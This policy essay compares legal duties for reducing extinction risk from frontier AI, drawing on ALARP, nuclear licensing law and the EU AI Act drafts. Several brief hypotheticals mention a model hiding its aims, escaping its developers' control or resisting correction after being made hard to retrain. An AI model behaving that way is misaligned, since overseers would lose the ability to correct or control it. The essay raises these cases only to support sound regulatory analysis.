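Regulators can let businesses weigh cost against most harms because mistakes can usually be corrected. The business can compensate the victims or their families, its insurer can raise premiums, and the regulator can tighten the rules after the first accident. None of this is possible after extinction, since nobody would be left to pay, to be compensated or to learn from what happened. If the ability to correct mistakes is the only reason to let businesses weigh cost against harm, we should not let them weigh it against the risk of extinction.

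In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a more moderate version. He says that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers for another six months buys such an option, because it can still release the model afterward. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back.

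Delay can also lead to deaths. If a model would help researchers find a cure six months sooner, the patients who die in the meantime cannot be compensated either. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, replies to this kind of objection that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. It argues, for example, that a country could avoid drilling many offshore oil wells by saving energy, at no appreciable risk. That reply works for oil, but a sick person may have no comparable substitute for a new medicine.

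A better reply is that a society that waits too long can still change its mind. Those who survive the delay eventually get the cure, whereas extinction would rule out that cure and every later one. This is a good reason to give up far more than usual to keep options open. It does not show that the size of the sacrifice is irrelevant, because keeping some options open means giving up more than they are worth.

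### Particle colliders and the benefits of physics

Physicists argued earlier about whether benefits may be weighed against the risk of extinction. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to collide gold nuclei at very high energies. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. One group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

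In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. On standard principles of risk aversion, a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people, so the limit was not reassuring by itself. Kent stressed that it was only an upper limit, and that the true risk might well be zero.

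Kent also compared the collider with nuclear waste. British policy limited the risk of a disposal-site accident that might kill about five people to 1 in a million a year. The world's population was more than a billion times larger than five. To treat everyone consistently, he argued, regulators should not accept a yearly risk of extinction above about 1 in a million billion. If they also counted future generations, the limit would be about 10 million times stricter.

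Critics told Kent that he had counted the harm from the risk and left out the benefits of the physics. He called this partly fair. It did not affect his point about the 120 deaths, because a government that refused to let an experiment kill 120 people would already know what science it was giving up. He conceded that the criticism applied more strongly to the stricter limits, because basic physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves huge numbers of lives, and even a small chance of that could exceed 1 in a million billion. But he wrote that anyone who relies on the benefits must admit to accepting a risk for their sake, and cannot also call the risk negligible, as the collider's defenders had.

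Kent's question poses a difficulty for a duty that is balanced against cost. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the developer in the worked example could build the 200-billion-dollar model once the risk fell to 1 in 400,000. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 20,000 expected deaths, and few governments would approve a project that was certain to kill 20,000 people. However, the promised benefits of advanced AI are much larger and more direct than those of a collider, so Kent's concession about benefits matters more here. His paper supports a very low ceiling on the risk, but one that takes into account the benefits people would give up.

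### People who never agreed to the risk

People may choose to risk their own lives, as a mountaineer does for pleasure or a miner does for better pay. But the people a frontier model might kill include billions who have never used it, own no shares in its developer and had no say in its release. If nobody may expose others to serious danger just to save himself money, then the developer may not leave out a safeguard because of its cost.

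ETUI-REHS (2007) made a similar objection to the British clause. A factory manager may reasonably leave a machine unrepaired if the repair would cost far more than the faulty parts it occasionally produces. The institute argued that applying the same reasoning to workers assumes a human life is not worth protecting above a certain price. Workers at least have wages and unions to bargain with. Kent imagined an industry that each year killed 10,000 people who had never chosen the danger. He thought it would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

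A rule that required consent from everyone put at risk would forbid almost everything people do. Drivers endanger pedestrians without their permission, and power stations pollute the air of people who buy their electricity elsewhere. Economists would also say that the value of a statistical life is not the price of any particular person.

A defender can answer that people tolerate traffic partly because most of them benefit from it and because public authorities set the speed limits. An AI company has much weaker authority to decide how much danger to impose on everyone else. But this objection applies only to letting the company decide. Elected governments could still choose to accept some risk for cheaper medicine or faster growth. The argument from consent therefore gives a much stronger reason to disregard the developer's private expense than to disregard losses to the public. The European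 rule for medical devices makes a similar distinction.

### The developer's own figures

A cost-balanced duty weighs the cost of a safeguard against the risk it would reduce. The developer supplies both estimates, because it knows what the safeguard would cost and has run most of the tests that bear on the risk. It also saves money if the cost estimate is high and the risk estimate is low. If the regulator cannot reliably correct these estimates, the developer can excuse itself from safeguards that the law meant it to adopt.

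The errors do not have to be large to remove the duty. Suppose a second filter costs 300 million dollars a year and prevents harm worth 100 million. The cost is three times the benefit, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer must run the filter. If the developer doubles the cost estimate and halves the benefit estimate, the ratio becomes 12, and the duty no longer applies.

A safety assessment can also mislead without anyone lying. In the collider debate, the second group of physicists first said that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and Kent attributed it to confusion. As he understood it, the American government had authorised the experiment partly on the strength of the original assessment, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. He wanted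 experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate about it.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, propose that AI developers should have to prove their products safe before selling them. They borrow Judge Weeramantry's point, from his dissent in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, that the party causing a danger often holds most of the information about it. They accept that international law does not yet clearly put the burden of proof on that party, and the International Court of Justice declined to do so in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

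However, ALARP already puts the burden of proof on the business, and a developer under a cost-blind duty could still slant the evidence by claiming that a safeguard was technically impossible or did no good. Excluding cost also removes the easier of the two numbers to audit, since the price of a filter is far easier to check than the probability of extinction.

The main advantage of a duty that ignores cost is that the regulator needs to know less about the risk. Weighing the second filter against its cost requires an estimate of how many catastrophes it would prevent, while requiring it regardless of cost takes only good evidence that it reduces the danger, which tests of the two filters can supply. This advantage applies to many measures but not all, because people can disagree about whether a delay, for example, reduces the danger at all. Such a duty also removes much of the benefit of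 a conveniently low estimate.

### When a rival skips the safeguard

Developers compete for customers, and some safeguards make a model slower, more expensive or less willing to answer. Druzin and colleagues quote a March 2023 open letter describing AI labs as locked in an "out-of-control race", and add that Chinese models have since intensified it. If the law lets each company count sales lost to a less careful rival as a cost of a safeguard, any safeguard can look disproportionate because a rival has left it out.

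Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 billion dollars to run, would drive away customers worth another 20 billion, and prevents harm worth 1.5 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must adopt it at any cost up to 15 billion. The running cost is well below that limit, but the total of 21 billion exceeds it, so the developer may refuse, and its rival may refuse for the same reason. Each company counts the 20 billion only because it expects the other to refuse. If both adopted the safeguard, neither would lose many customers to the other, and each would pay about 1 billion.

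A legislature could deal with this by letting developers weigh other costs but telling them to leave out any loss that arises only because a competitor has broken the rule or skipped the safeguard. Developers might then enter the same loss under another heading, such as delay or reduced quality. Inspectors would have to look for these relabeled losses, which they would not need to do if the duty ignored cost entirely.

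Neither solution works well if the law doesn't bind serious rivals. A country that imposed a cost-blind duty on its own developers could slow them down while foreign companies carried on, and its developers could not use the need to keep up as an excuse for breaching the duty. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's threat to human survival and to cooperate in doing so. They rely on the right to life and the precautionary principle, but admit that what the principle requires of states remains unclear. This competition is a strong reason for a rule that binds everyone, but a weaker reason for making that rule cost-blind.

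### A rule that holds under pressure

The pressure to cut corners is greatest just before a release, when a company has spent billions of dollars and a rival may be a few weeks behind. If the duty depends on cost, the developer can argue at that moment that a safeguard is too expensive. If an inspector only has to check whether the developer has done what the law requires, the developer has less to argue about and the inspector has a simpler position to defend.

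Governments face this pressure too. Sunstein (2006) observes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far in the future. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable levels of risk well before any dangerous experiment. Otherwise, he warned, the public may see an assurance that the risk looks fairly low as an excuse for a decision already made.

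But "as far as possible" is a short rule, not a clear one, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a developer has done everything possible. The Commission lost in Luxembourg partly because it could not explain the absolute duty it was arguing for. A rule that inspectors can check has to be more specific, for example that two outside teams must attack the model for three months before its release. Whoever chooses three months rather than six is likely to consider cost.

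Still, it matters when that person decides. A legislature that settles on three months in advance can hear from everyone affected, and no single product depends on the answer. The developer must then comply whatever the delay costs, as long as the regulator is willing to enforce the rule. Firm requirements like this do not have to rest on a duty that ignores cost, since British inspectors also hold businesses to recognised good practice without weighing the cost each time.

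### Choosing the cheapest way to a fixed goal

Under a rule that puts no price on safety, cost-effectiveness analysis can still help decide which safeguards should come first. It finds the cheapest way to reach a given goal, whereas cost-benefit analysis also assesses whether the goal is worth the money.

Suppose the law requires a developer to catch 90% of the dangerous requests that its first filter misses. The developer could add a second filter for $300 million a year, human reviewers for $500 million, or extra training of the model for $120 million. Under cost-effectiveness analysis, it would choose the training, provided that it works as well as the others, but it could not argue that $120 million is too much. If skilled staff are the scarce resource, the developer can rank its tests by how much risk each removes per week of staff time, again without putting a value on anyone's life.

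This method cannot determine how much risk reduction to require. Catching 99% of the missed requests might cost ten times as much as catching 90%, and whoever sets the target has to decide whether to require it. A duty to reduce risk as far as possible removes that decision, because it requires catching as many as possible. Cost can then affect only the order of the work and the choice between equally good methods.

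Druzin and colleagues use the distinction against critics who say that the certain benefits of AI outweigh its speculative dangers. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an influential statement of the precautionary principle, tells states not to postpone "cost-effective measures" for lack of certainty. Druzin and colleagues argue that a measure can be cost-effective in this sense without passing a cost-benefit test. They also cite Sunstein, whose 2005 book *Laws of Fear* is a favourite of the critics. There he accepted a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and asked regulators to choose the least costly way to achieve their goals. Druzin and colleagues conclude that he does not advocate cost-benefit analysis for such risks.

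Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives these arguments less support. Knightian uncertainty exists when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks AI may be such a case. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

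One response is to apply the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule reasonable when people cannot judge the probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst result. Sunstein doubts that regulators can care so little about the gains. He writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

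Sunstein therefore says regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by ruling it out. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein would probably not ban it, because the possible loss is so small beside the possible gain. If the worst case is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes much more attractive. He describes this approach as a rough cost-benefit analysis that works without probabilities.

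For frontier AI, Sunstein's questions are easy to answer about inexpensive safeguards such as a second filter, because extinction is far worse than any other outcome and the filter takes little away from the public. They are hard to answer about whether to build a very powerful model at all, because people disagree most about what society would lose without it. Sunstein thus supports strong precautions against extinction, but he also considers what society gives up by taking them.

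### Whether a high disproportion factor would do as well

A legislature could accept most of these arguments and still weigh cost against risk, using a disproportion factor of 1,000 instead of 10. In the worked example, the developer would then have to delay for six months unless the model's total risk was below about 1 in 800 million. British courts have been strict when the danger is grave. Stewart writes that the defence of reasonable practicability hardly ever succeeds for employers prosecuted under the 1974 Act for failing to protect their workers. ETUI-REHS reports that the judges in *Latimer v AEC* (1953) excused an employer who had not shut a factory with an oily floor, but indicated that a danger of fire would have changed the result.

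Britain made this argument to Mengozzi, but it did not persuade him. He thought that employers might rarely win, but that the law should not let them try, as a matter of principle. With AI there is also a practical reason, because a low enough risk estimate would excuse the developer under any finite factor. A developer that reports a risk of 1 in a billion no longer owes the delay even with a factor of 1,000, and no regulator could show that the true figure was 1 in 100 million.

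If the low estimate is right, the same feature counts against a duty that ignores cost. The developer would have to spend 10 billion dollars on the delay to cut a 1 in a billion risk by a tenth, which would prevent less than one expected death. A high factor would spare the developer that expense, but only if the regulator believed the estimate.

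## What "as far as possible" means when the developer could decide not to build

Taken literally, a duty to reduce risk as far as possible forbids every model that carries any risk. A developer that has spent 10 billion dollars on a six-month delay has still not done everything possible, because it could abandon the model, which would remove all of the risk and require no new technology. If the law gives cost no weight, the 200 billion dollars the developer would lose by abandoning the model is no excuse for continuing.

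Such a ban would treat a model with a 1 in a trillion chance of causing extinction the same way as one with a 1 in 10 chance. It would also be an odd way to legislate, because lawmakers who want to prohibit something usually name it. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe it, the European Commission's draft AI Act named the systems it prohibited, such as manipulative ones, and applied the words "as far as possible" (AFAP) to high-risk systems that it meant to allow. Changing the wording to "technically feasible", as Advocate General Mengozzi preferred in the British workplace case, does not solve the problem, because an employer can always close the workshop.

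"Possible" therefore has to mean something narrower. It could cover only measures that still leave the developer with a model, only those that preserve the model's benefits, or only those available with established technology.

### Three narrower meanings

The Commission's draft gives some support to the view that the duty covers only measures compatible with building the model. It required developers to reduce risk as far as possible "through adequate design and development", which does not naturally include deciding not to build a product. Under this product reading, the developer must tighten security and delay the release but need not abandon the model. The reading assumes that someone else decides whether the model should exist.

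The delay has no natural end, however. After six months, the developer could wait another six and still build the model, and enough delays in a row amount to a ban. Whether the developer must remove a dangerous capability depends on what counts as the same model. If the product is a general-purpose assistant, a version with less knowledge of virology is still that product, so the developer must remove the capability. If the developer calls it a research tool for virologists, removing the capability would make it a different product, so the duty would not require it. A developer that writes its own product description could therefore protect its riskiest features by listing them there.

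European medical device law suggests that "as far as possible" takes lost benefits into account, since it requires risk reduction only where this does not worsen the benefit-risk ratio. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that the Commission's draft AI Act closely followed the medical device wording but left out this qualification, and they could not tell why. They think the omission implies a strict duty that ignores lost benefits. If a legislature restored the qualification, someone would have to measure benefits and risks well enough to compare changes in them.

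The ratio does not get worse as long as a measure removes at least as large a share of the risk as of the benefits. In the worked example, the delay removes a tenth of the extinction risk, so the developer must delay if the public loses no more than a tenth of the model's benefits. Removing the capability cuts the risk by a fifth, so the developer must remove it if the public loses no more than a fifth. Tighter security removes only a hundredth of the risk but takes almost nothing from the public. Not building reduces both the benefits and the risk to zero, so the ratio is undefined. A court would probably say that a measure that destroys every benefit makes the ratio worse, but the arithmetic does not show whether it does.

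Comparing ratios of benefit to expected harm can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 100 and expected harm worth 10, and a safeguard would cut these to 60 and 3. The ratio doubles from 10 to 20, so the developer must adopt the safeguard, yet the net gain to the public falls from 90 to 57. A legislature could instead tell developers to compare net gains, in which case a developer should not build a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. Under either method, the developer must do much of the weighing that a cost-blind duty was supposed to avoid, although it weighs the public's losses rather than its own expenses.

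A state-of-the-art reading requires the developer to do only what established technology allows. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that medical device assessors now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible. This assumes that established methods are good enough, which may be false for a young technology that could cause extinction. The developer would have to match established security methods, and delay only for as long as established tests take. It would have to remove the capability only if a reliable method of doing so had moved beyond laboratory research. Because deciding not to build is not a technology, the developer would not have to abandon the model.

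| Meaning of "possible" | A. Tighter security | B. Six-month delay | C. Removing a capability | D. Not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compatible with building the model | Yes | Yes, perhaps repeatedly | Depends on the product description | No |
| Preserves the benefit-risk ratio | Yes | If at most a tenth of the benefits are lost | If at most a fifth of the benefits are lost | Probably not |
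| Available in the state of the art | If the methods are established | Only as long as established tests take | If a reliable method exists | No |

### Three hard cases

A developer can make a model safer by training it to refuse more requests, up to the point where it refuses everything and is useless. The product reading does not rule out this extreme, because the developer could still release a model that answers nothing. The developer would therefore have to keep adding refusals until it had paid for a frontier model that wasn't worth selling, which would effectively be a ban.

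The benefit reading avoids this result, for the same reason that the maker of an electrosurgical unit does not have to lower its power so far that it stops cutting. Suppose that refusing questions about making pathogens more dangerous removes 30 percent of the risk and 1 percent of the benefits. Refusing all questions about microbiology would remove another 5 percent of the original risk and 10 percent of the original benefits. The developer would have to make the first set of refusals but not the second. An assessor has to judge each step separately to reach this answer, because the two steps together still give a better ratio of benefit to risk than the original model had. On the state-of-the-art reading, the developer would adopt the refusals that are already established practice.

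The case is harder when a safeguard needs more research. Suppose researchers expect that in two years they will have a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims. If "possible" is read literally, the developer must wait, because it can. On the state-of-the-art reading, it could release the model even the day before the test was ready, because under the Commission's draft definition, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote, the state of the art does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage".

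Under the product reading, the answer depends on the date used to judge what is possible, so a statute would have to specify that date. The test does not exist on the planned release date, but it may well exist within the life of the project, and the developer can wait for it and still build the model. Under the benefit reading, the developer must weigh the risk that the test would remove against what the public would lose in two years of delay. It must also account for the chance that the research fails. If the test would remove half of the risk but has only an even chance of working, the expected reduction is a quarter. The developer may wait indefinitely if it must hold the release until the research succeeds and there is no final date.

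Some safeguards reduce one extinction-scale hazard and increase another. Suppose a developer can make its model very hard to retrain. Anyone who stole the model would struggle to remove its refusals, but the developer would also struggle to correct it if it began to pursue goals nobody intended. If the risk of catastrophic misuse falls from 5 to 2 in 10,000 and the risk of losing control rises from 5 to 6 in 10,000, the total falls from 10 to 8 in 10,000.

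If the duty applies to the total risk, the developer must adopt this safeguard. If it applies to each hazard separately, the developer cannot comply, because adopting the safeguard makes the risk of losing control higher than it could be, and not adopting it does the same for the risk of misuse. None of the narrower meanings of "possible" solves this, because they determine which measures count, not how to combine the hazards.

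At least for the systems it calls high-risk, the final AI Act requires that both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk be acceptable (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). A developer can meet that requirement by reducing these risks to an acceptable level. But it cannot always reduce the risk from each hazard to its lowest possible level at the same time, so a duty to minimise risk has to specify the total risk.

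Adding up the hazards also weakens one of the best arguments for a duty that ignores cost, which is that the regulator needs to know less about the size of the risk. The regulator would need to know how much the safeguard raises the risk of losing control, as well as whether it prevents theft. If it raised the risk of losing control to 9 in 10,000 instead of 6, it would increase the total risk, to 11 in 10,000.

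### Full compliance with a dangerous model

A narrower meaning of "possible" avoids the ban, but it may allow a developer to comply while a large risk remains. Suppose the developer tightens its security, delays the release and removes the capability, and no other safeguard exists. On the product reading, it has done everything the law requires, even though the remaining risk of extinction is 6.9 in 10,000, or about 5.5 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

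A duty that covers only available safeguards can produce perverse results. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, and nobody knows how to make it safer. Another has a 1 in a million chance, but its developer has left out a cheap filter that would reduce the risk slightly. Only the first developer has complied, even though its model is far more dangerous.

ALARP has the same weakness if the law does not count abandoning the model as a safeguard, because a developer can adopt every proportionate safeguard and still leave a large risk. British regulators therefore also need the tolerability limit.

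Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the estimated risk, from ALARP, which they treat as another kind of criterion for accepting risk. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer that expected such a failure every thousand hours would not meet that standard, even if it could show that it had tried everything. ALARP and AFAP measure what the business has done about a risk, which is a separate matter from whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed.

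Device law includes such a judgement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that it matters whether the manufacturer has reduced the risks as far as possible, but the final decision depends on whether the overall balance of benefit and risk is acceptable. The Commission's draft AI Act also required that the residual risk be "judged acceptable", but that wording doesn't specify who judges. By default, developers were to certify themselves, so a company that had run out of safeguards could also decide that the remaining risk was low enough.

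The timing of the judgement also matters, because an authority that judges the risk only at release has already let the developer take part of it. Koessler and colleagues point out that much of the risk may come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run and whether to release the finished model. A developer that decides not to train the model avoids the whole risk. If it trains the model but doesn't release it, someone could still steal the model, or the model could escape the staff's control.

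Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate judges of how much risk is too much, but recommend that numerical limits inform these decisions rather than determine them while risk estimates are so unreliable. This leaves the decision-maker considerable discretion. Under German nuclear law, the decision belongs to a licensing authority, and the law treats refusing a licence as an ordinary outcome.

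### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972, German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces plutonium that can serve as new fuel. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for such reactors, and it referred the question to the country's highest court.

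The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It held that only the legislature could decide whether to permit nuclear energy at all, and that the legislature had done so. The licensing authority then had to apply the principle of the best possible protection. The probability of an accident had to be "as low as possible", and lower the more serious the potential harm.

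The statute requires *necessary* precautions, and the court ruled that this duty is not limited to what is technically feasible today. If the latest scientific knowledge shows that a precaution is necessary, but engineers cannot yet achieve it, the authority may not grant the licence. Ernst Benda, then the court's president, quoted this part of the ruling in a lecture that appears in Benda, Joschek and colleagues (1981), *Technische Risiken und Recht*. The state-of-the-art reading of AFAP would excuse a developer from taking a precaution that nobody can yet build, whereas the German rule would stop the project.

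The court also warned, in a remark Benda quotes, that demanding absolute safety would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and largely rule out official approval of technology. The authority may therefore grant a licence once damage is "practically excluded" in light of current science and technology. The court said everyone has to bear the residual risk as part of living in society. According to Rybski, this idea is controversial, but the court has applied it consistently.

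Benda found no direct answer in the ruling on whether cost may count. The legal scholars Breuer and Marburger had proposed that operators must avert actual dangers regardless of cost, while precautions against more remote risks could depend on technical feasibility and reasonable expense. Benda thought this approach was at least constitutionally defensible, as long as cost did not determine whether a precaution was scientifically necessary. Under their approach, German law would resemble the British system, where cost matters only when a risk is below the tolerability limit.

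Authorities still have to decide where residual risk begins, and the answer depends on the possible harm. In the Federal Administrative Court's *Judgment of 21 January 2021*, an environmental association objected to the licence for dismantling the Isar 1 nuclear plant, partly because terrorists might crash an aircraft into new storage areas for low- and medium-level radioactive material. The court had ruled in 2012 that licensing authorities must guard against deliberate crashes. But it let the authority treat a crash on these storage areas as residual risk, an "inescapable remainder" that required no further measures, because the material posed little danger and was an unlikely target.

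The Kalkar test would separate the frontier AI cases that a literal AFAP treats alike. Nobody could call a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction practically excluded, so the authority would have to refuse the model unless the developer found much better safeguards. If the two-year test for hidden aims was necessary, the developer would have to wait for it. A model whose risk really was 1 in a trillion could probably go ahead. The developer would never have to decide that its own model should not exist, because the authority would refuse it.

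However, the court gave no number for "practically excluded", and Benda accepted that the phrase does not draw a certain line, because applying it requires a value judgement. With reactors, the authority can at least study known ways a core might melt. Experts on AI do not agree on how a loss of control would happen, so they would find it much harder to show that it was practically excluded. The test also depends on a legislature having already chosen to allow the technology. The judges in *Kalkar* left that choice to the politicians and said that new developments might oblige them to reconsider it.

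In 2011 the German legislature reconsidered nuclear power and passed a law ending power generation at 17 plants. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) found the law unreasonable in one respect, because it kept two of the companies that challenged it from using a substantial part of the electricity volumes allotted to them in 2002. The German constitution can protect investments that businesses make expecting the law to stay the same. A government that wants to be free to refuse a frontier model would therefore do better to require a licence before the developer spends billions of dollars on training it.

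## How the state of the art raises or lowers the duty

If a developer owes only what established technology allows, it owes more each time the technology improves. For example, once a reliable test for hidden aims exists, the developer must run it, even though the legislature hasn't changed the law. This is called the ratchet effect, after a wheel that turns in only one direction.

The duty usually rises after one developer builds a safeguard and shows that it works. Assessors and the people who write technical standards then come to treat the safeguard as part of the state of the art, and no other developer can claim to have reduced risk as far as possible without it. Developers also tend to keep the safeguard, because if they dropped it they would have to defend a higher risk than they had already achieved.

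Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction each year. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, removing that risk is worth $8 billion a year. Developers keep inventing safeguards that each cost $100 million a year to run and halve the remaining risk. The first is worth $4 billion a year, the second $2 billion, and the seventh only about $62 million. A duty that ignores cost requires every new safeguard. If the law weighs cost with a disproportion factor of 1, the developer may stop after the sixth. With a factor of 10, it may stop after the ninth, when the remaining risk is about 1 in 5 billion a year.

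On paper, cost can therefore stop the duty from rising with the state of the art under ALARP, but not under AFAP. In practice, British inspectors seldom weigh cost against risk reduction, because they usually ask whether a business follows relevant good practice, and that standard also rises over time.

### Relevant good practice

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for nuclear inspectors, distinguishes good practice from best practice, which goes further than the law requires. It says inspectors should not normally consider best practice. Under the same approach, one AI company's impressive new safeguard would not immediately bind its competitors.

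But ONR expects good practice to change as people learn more about a hazard, as technology improves, or as some ways of controlling a risk stop being acceptable. Good practice can come from an official code, a regulator's guidance, an industry standard, or well-established but unwritten habits. Once most companies in an industry have adopted a safeguard, inspectors may begin to expect it from the rest. A company may use another method, but ONR does not usually accept weaker protection than current good practice provides.

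Cost carries little weight once a measure has become good practice. ONR's guide tells inspectors that a business should not use cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless its alternative is at least as good. The business could still defend itself in court, because good practice has no statutory force and a court could find the cost of a measure grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But cost matters mostly earlier, while a measure is still new. Suppose a rich developer adopts the tenth safeguard in the example to reassure its customers, and its rivals copy it. Inspectors might soon expect every developer to have it, even though the duty never required it.

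The ratchet also applies to plants already running. ONR expects their owners to compare them with modern good practice, including standards that did not exist when the plant was built. An owner who cannot reasonably bring an old plant fully up to date must still look for partial improvements. ONR may let the owner make no improvements if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, and the time left is short compared with the plant's design life. A legislature that copied this exception for AI would need to keep the comparison with design life, because a model's whole commercial life would probably fit within ten years.

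*The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016), a report that ONR commissioned from the consultancy NERA, describes a more explicit limit on new safety requirements in American nuclear law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may order an existing plant to add a safeguard only if the safeguard would substantially increase protection or is needed for "adequate protection", a level that every plant must reach regardless of cost. The NRC has never formally defined that level, so how much the rule limits its orders depends partly on what its officials consider adequate.

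### What happened to British reactors

Radov and colleagues interviewed ONR's inspectors and the companies they regulate. At operating reactors, ALARP seemed to require little more than relevant good practice, and hardly anyone mentioned disproportion. In reviews of new reactor designs, ONR had a strong policy of excluding any knowledge of costs other than its own fees. The consultants thought this policy was bound to lead to excessive costs, though they could not say how large those costs were.

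Despite persistent questioning, they found only one case in which ONR had assessed a cost-benefit analysis as part of a decision, and the analysis mattered little. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, regulators changed their ideas of good practice on relieving pressure inside a damaged reactor building. ONR asked NNB, a subsidiary of the French company EDF, to show that its planned EPR reactor did not need a filtered vent. The dispute took three years to resolve. NNB had to calculate the probability of some accident sequences down to 1 in 10 billion a year, which it considered excessive.

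The companies in these interviews had an interest in cheaper regulation, and the consultants did not judge the engineering. They also called ONR an impressive safety regulator. They had heard of problems that ONR found after regulators in other countries had missed them, and the corrections then spread worldwide. The ratchet contributed to those improvements as well as to the costs.

A British review of a Japanese reactor design shows how good practice in one country can add to what another has already accepted. Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for approval in 2013. In the second of the review's four steps, ONR listed the ventilation among the subjects that needed more work, so that the designs would match British codes, standards and relevant good practice. By the final step, according to the Environment Agency's *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2017),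 both the ventilation system and the system that supplies sealing steam to the turbines used high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which trap very fine particles.

The Environment Agency also required Hitachi-GE to show that its discharges would not exceed those of comparable power stations around the world. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Mechanical Engineering* (2017) describes a hoist for lowering packaged spent fuel down a shaft. ONR did not at first see enough evidence that the hoist met British good practice, and accepted it only after Hitachi-GE revised the design.

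Devanney, who argues for cheaper nuclear power and lighter regulation, is much more critical of the filters. He writes that Japan required them only on the radioactive waste building, while ONR wanted them on every ventilation outlet, which meant redesigning most of the system. By his account, the designer calculated that the change would lower the yearly dose to the most exposed member of the public from 2.2 to 2.1 microsieverts, a difference of about the dose from eating a banana. He says that ONR accepted the figure but still insisted on the filters, because other designs had complied and so the filters were clearly achievable.

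The regulators' documents confirm that there was a concern about British good practice and that the final design included the filters. The dose figures and ONR's supposed reason come from Devanney, who gives no source for them. He also dates the approval to 2019, although the regulators finished assessing the design in 2017. He describes a standard that did not let ONR consider cost, but under ALARP the designer could have argued that the redesign was grossly disproportionate.

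If his dose figures are right, that argument would have had some force. In 2015, Radov and colleagues report, the NRC proposed valuing each person-rem avoided at $5,100. At that rate, sparing one person 0.1 microsieverts is worth about 5 cents. If a million people were each spared that much every year for 60 years, the benefit would be about $3 million, or $31 million with a disproportion factor of 10. This estimate is generous because most people would gain less than the most exposed person, but it leaves out any good the filters might do in an accident. Devanney does not say what the redesign cost. By his account, the company dropped its plan in 2020 to build two of the reactors in Wales for financial reasons, after failing to get the subsidy it wanted, so the case does not show that the filters stopped the project.

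Filter standards have continued to change. In *Best available techniques for the UK HPR1000 design*, its review of a later reactor, the Environment Agency told any future operator to consider better ways of sealing HEPA filters. The builders of other new plants, including Hinkley Point C, were still only considering these improvements. The operator could choose not to adopt them but would have to explain why.

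### Attempts to slow the ratchet

In November 2025 the UK government published *Ways of Working*, which sets out ten principles for applying ALARP in the nuclear industry. The government drafted them with the regulators and the companies. *Ways of Working* reminds regulators and companies that the duty is not to minimise risk at any cost, and it asks managers to limit the "ratcheting up" of requirements by their own staff. It also says that if a risk is hard to distinguish from those people accept in everyday life, that should help everyone decide when they have enough evidence.

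The principles also warn against letting cautious assumptions accumulate. If engineers at three stages of an assessment each overstate the risk by a factor of three out of caution, the final estimate is 27 times too high. Companies told the government that excessive caution had sometimes increased another kind of risk.

It is too early to know whether the principles will change much, and they add no new requirements. The UK government wants regulators to accept established good practice without new studies and to respect earlier decisions, which should slow the rise in what the duty requires. But it also wants them to be open to emerging good practice, which could speed up that rise. The government did not assess whether the principles would suit other industries.

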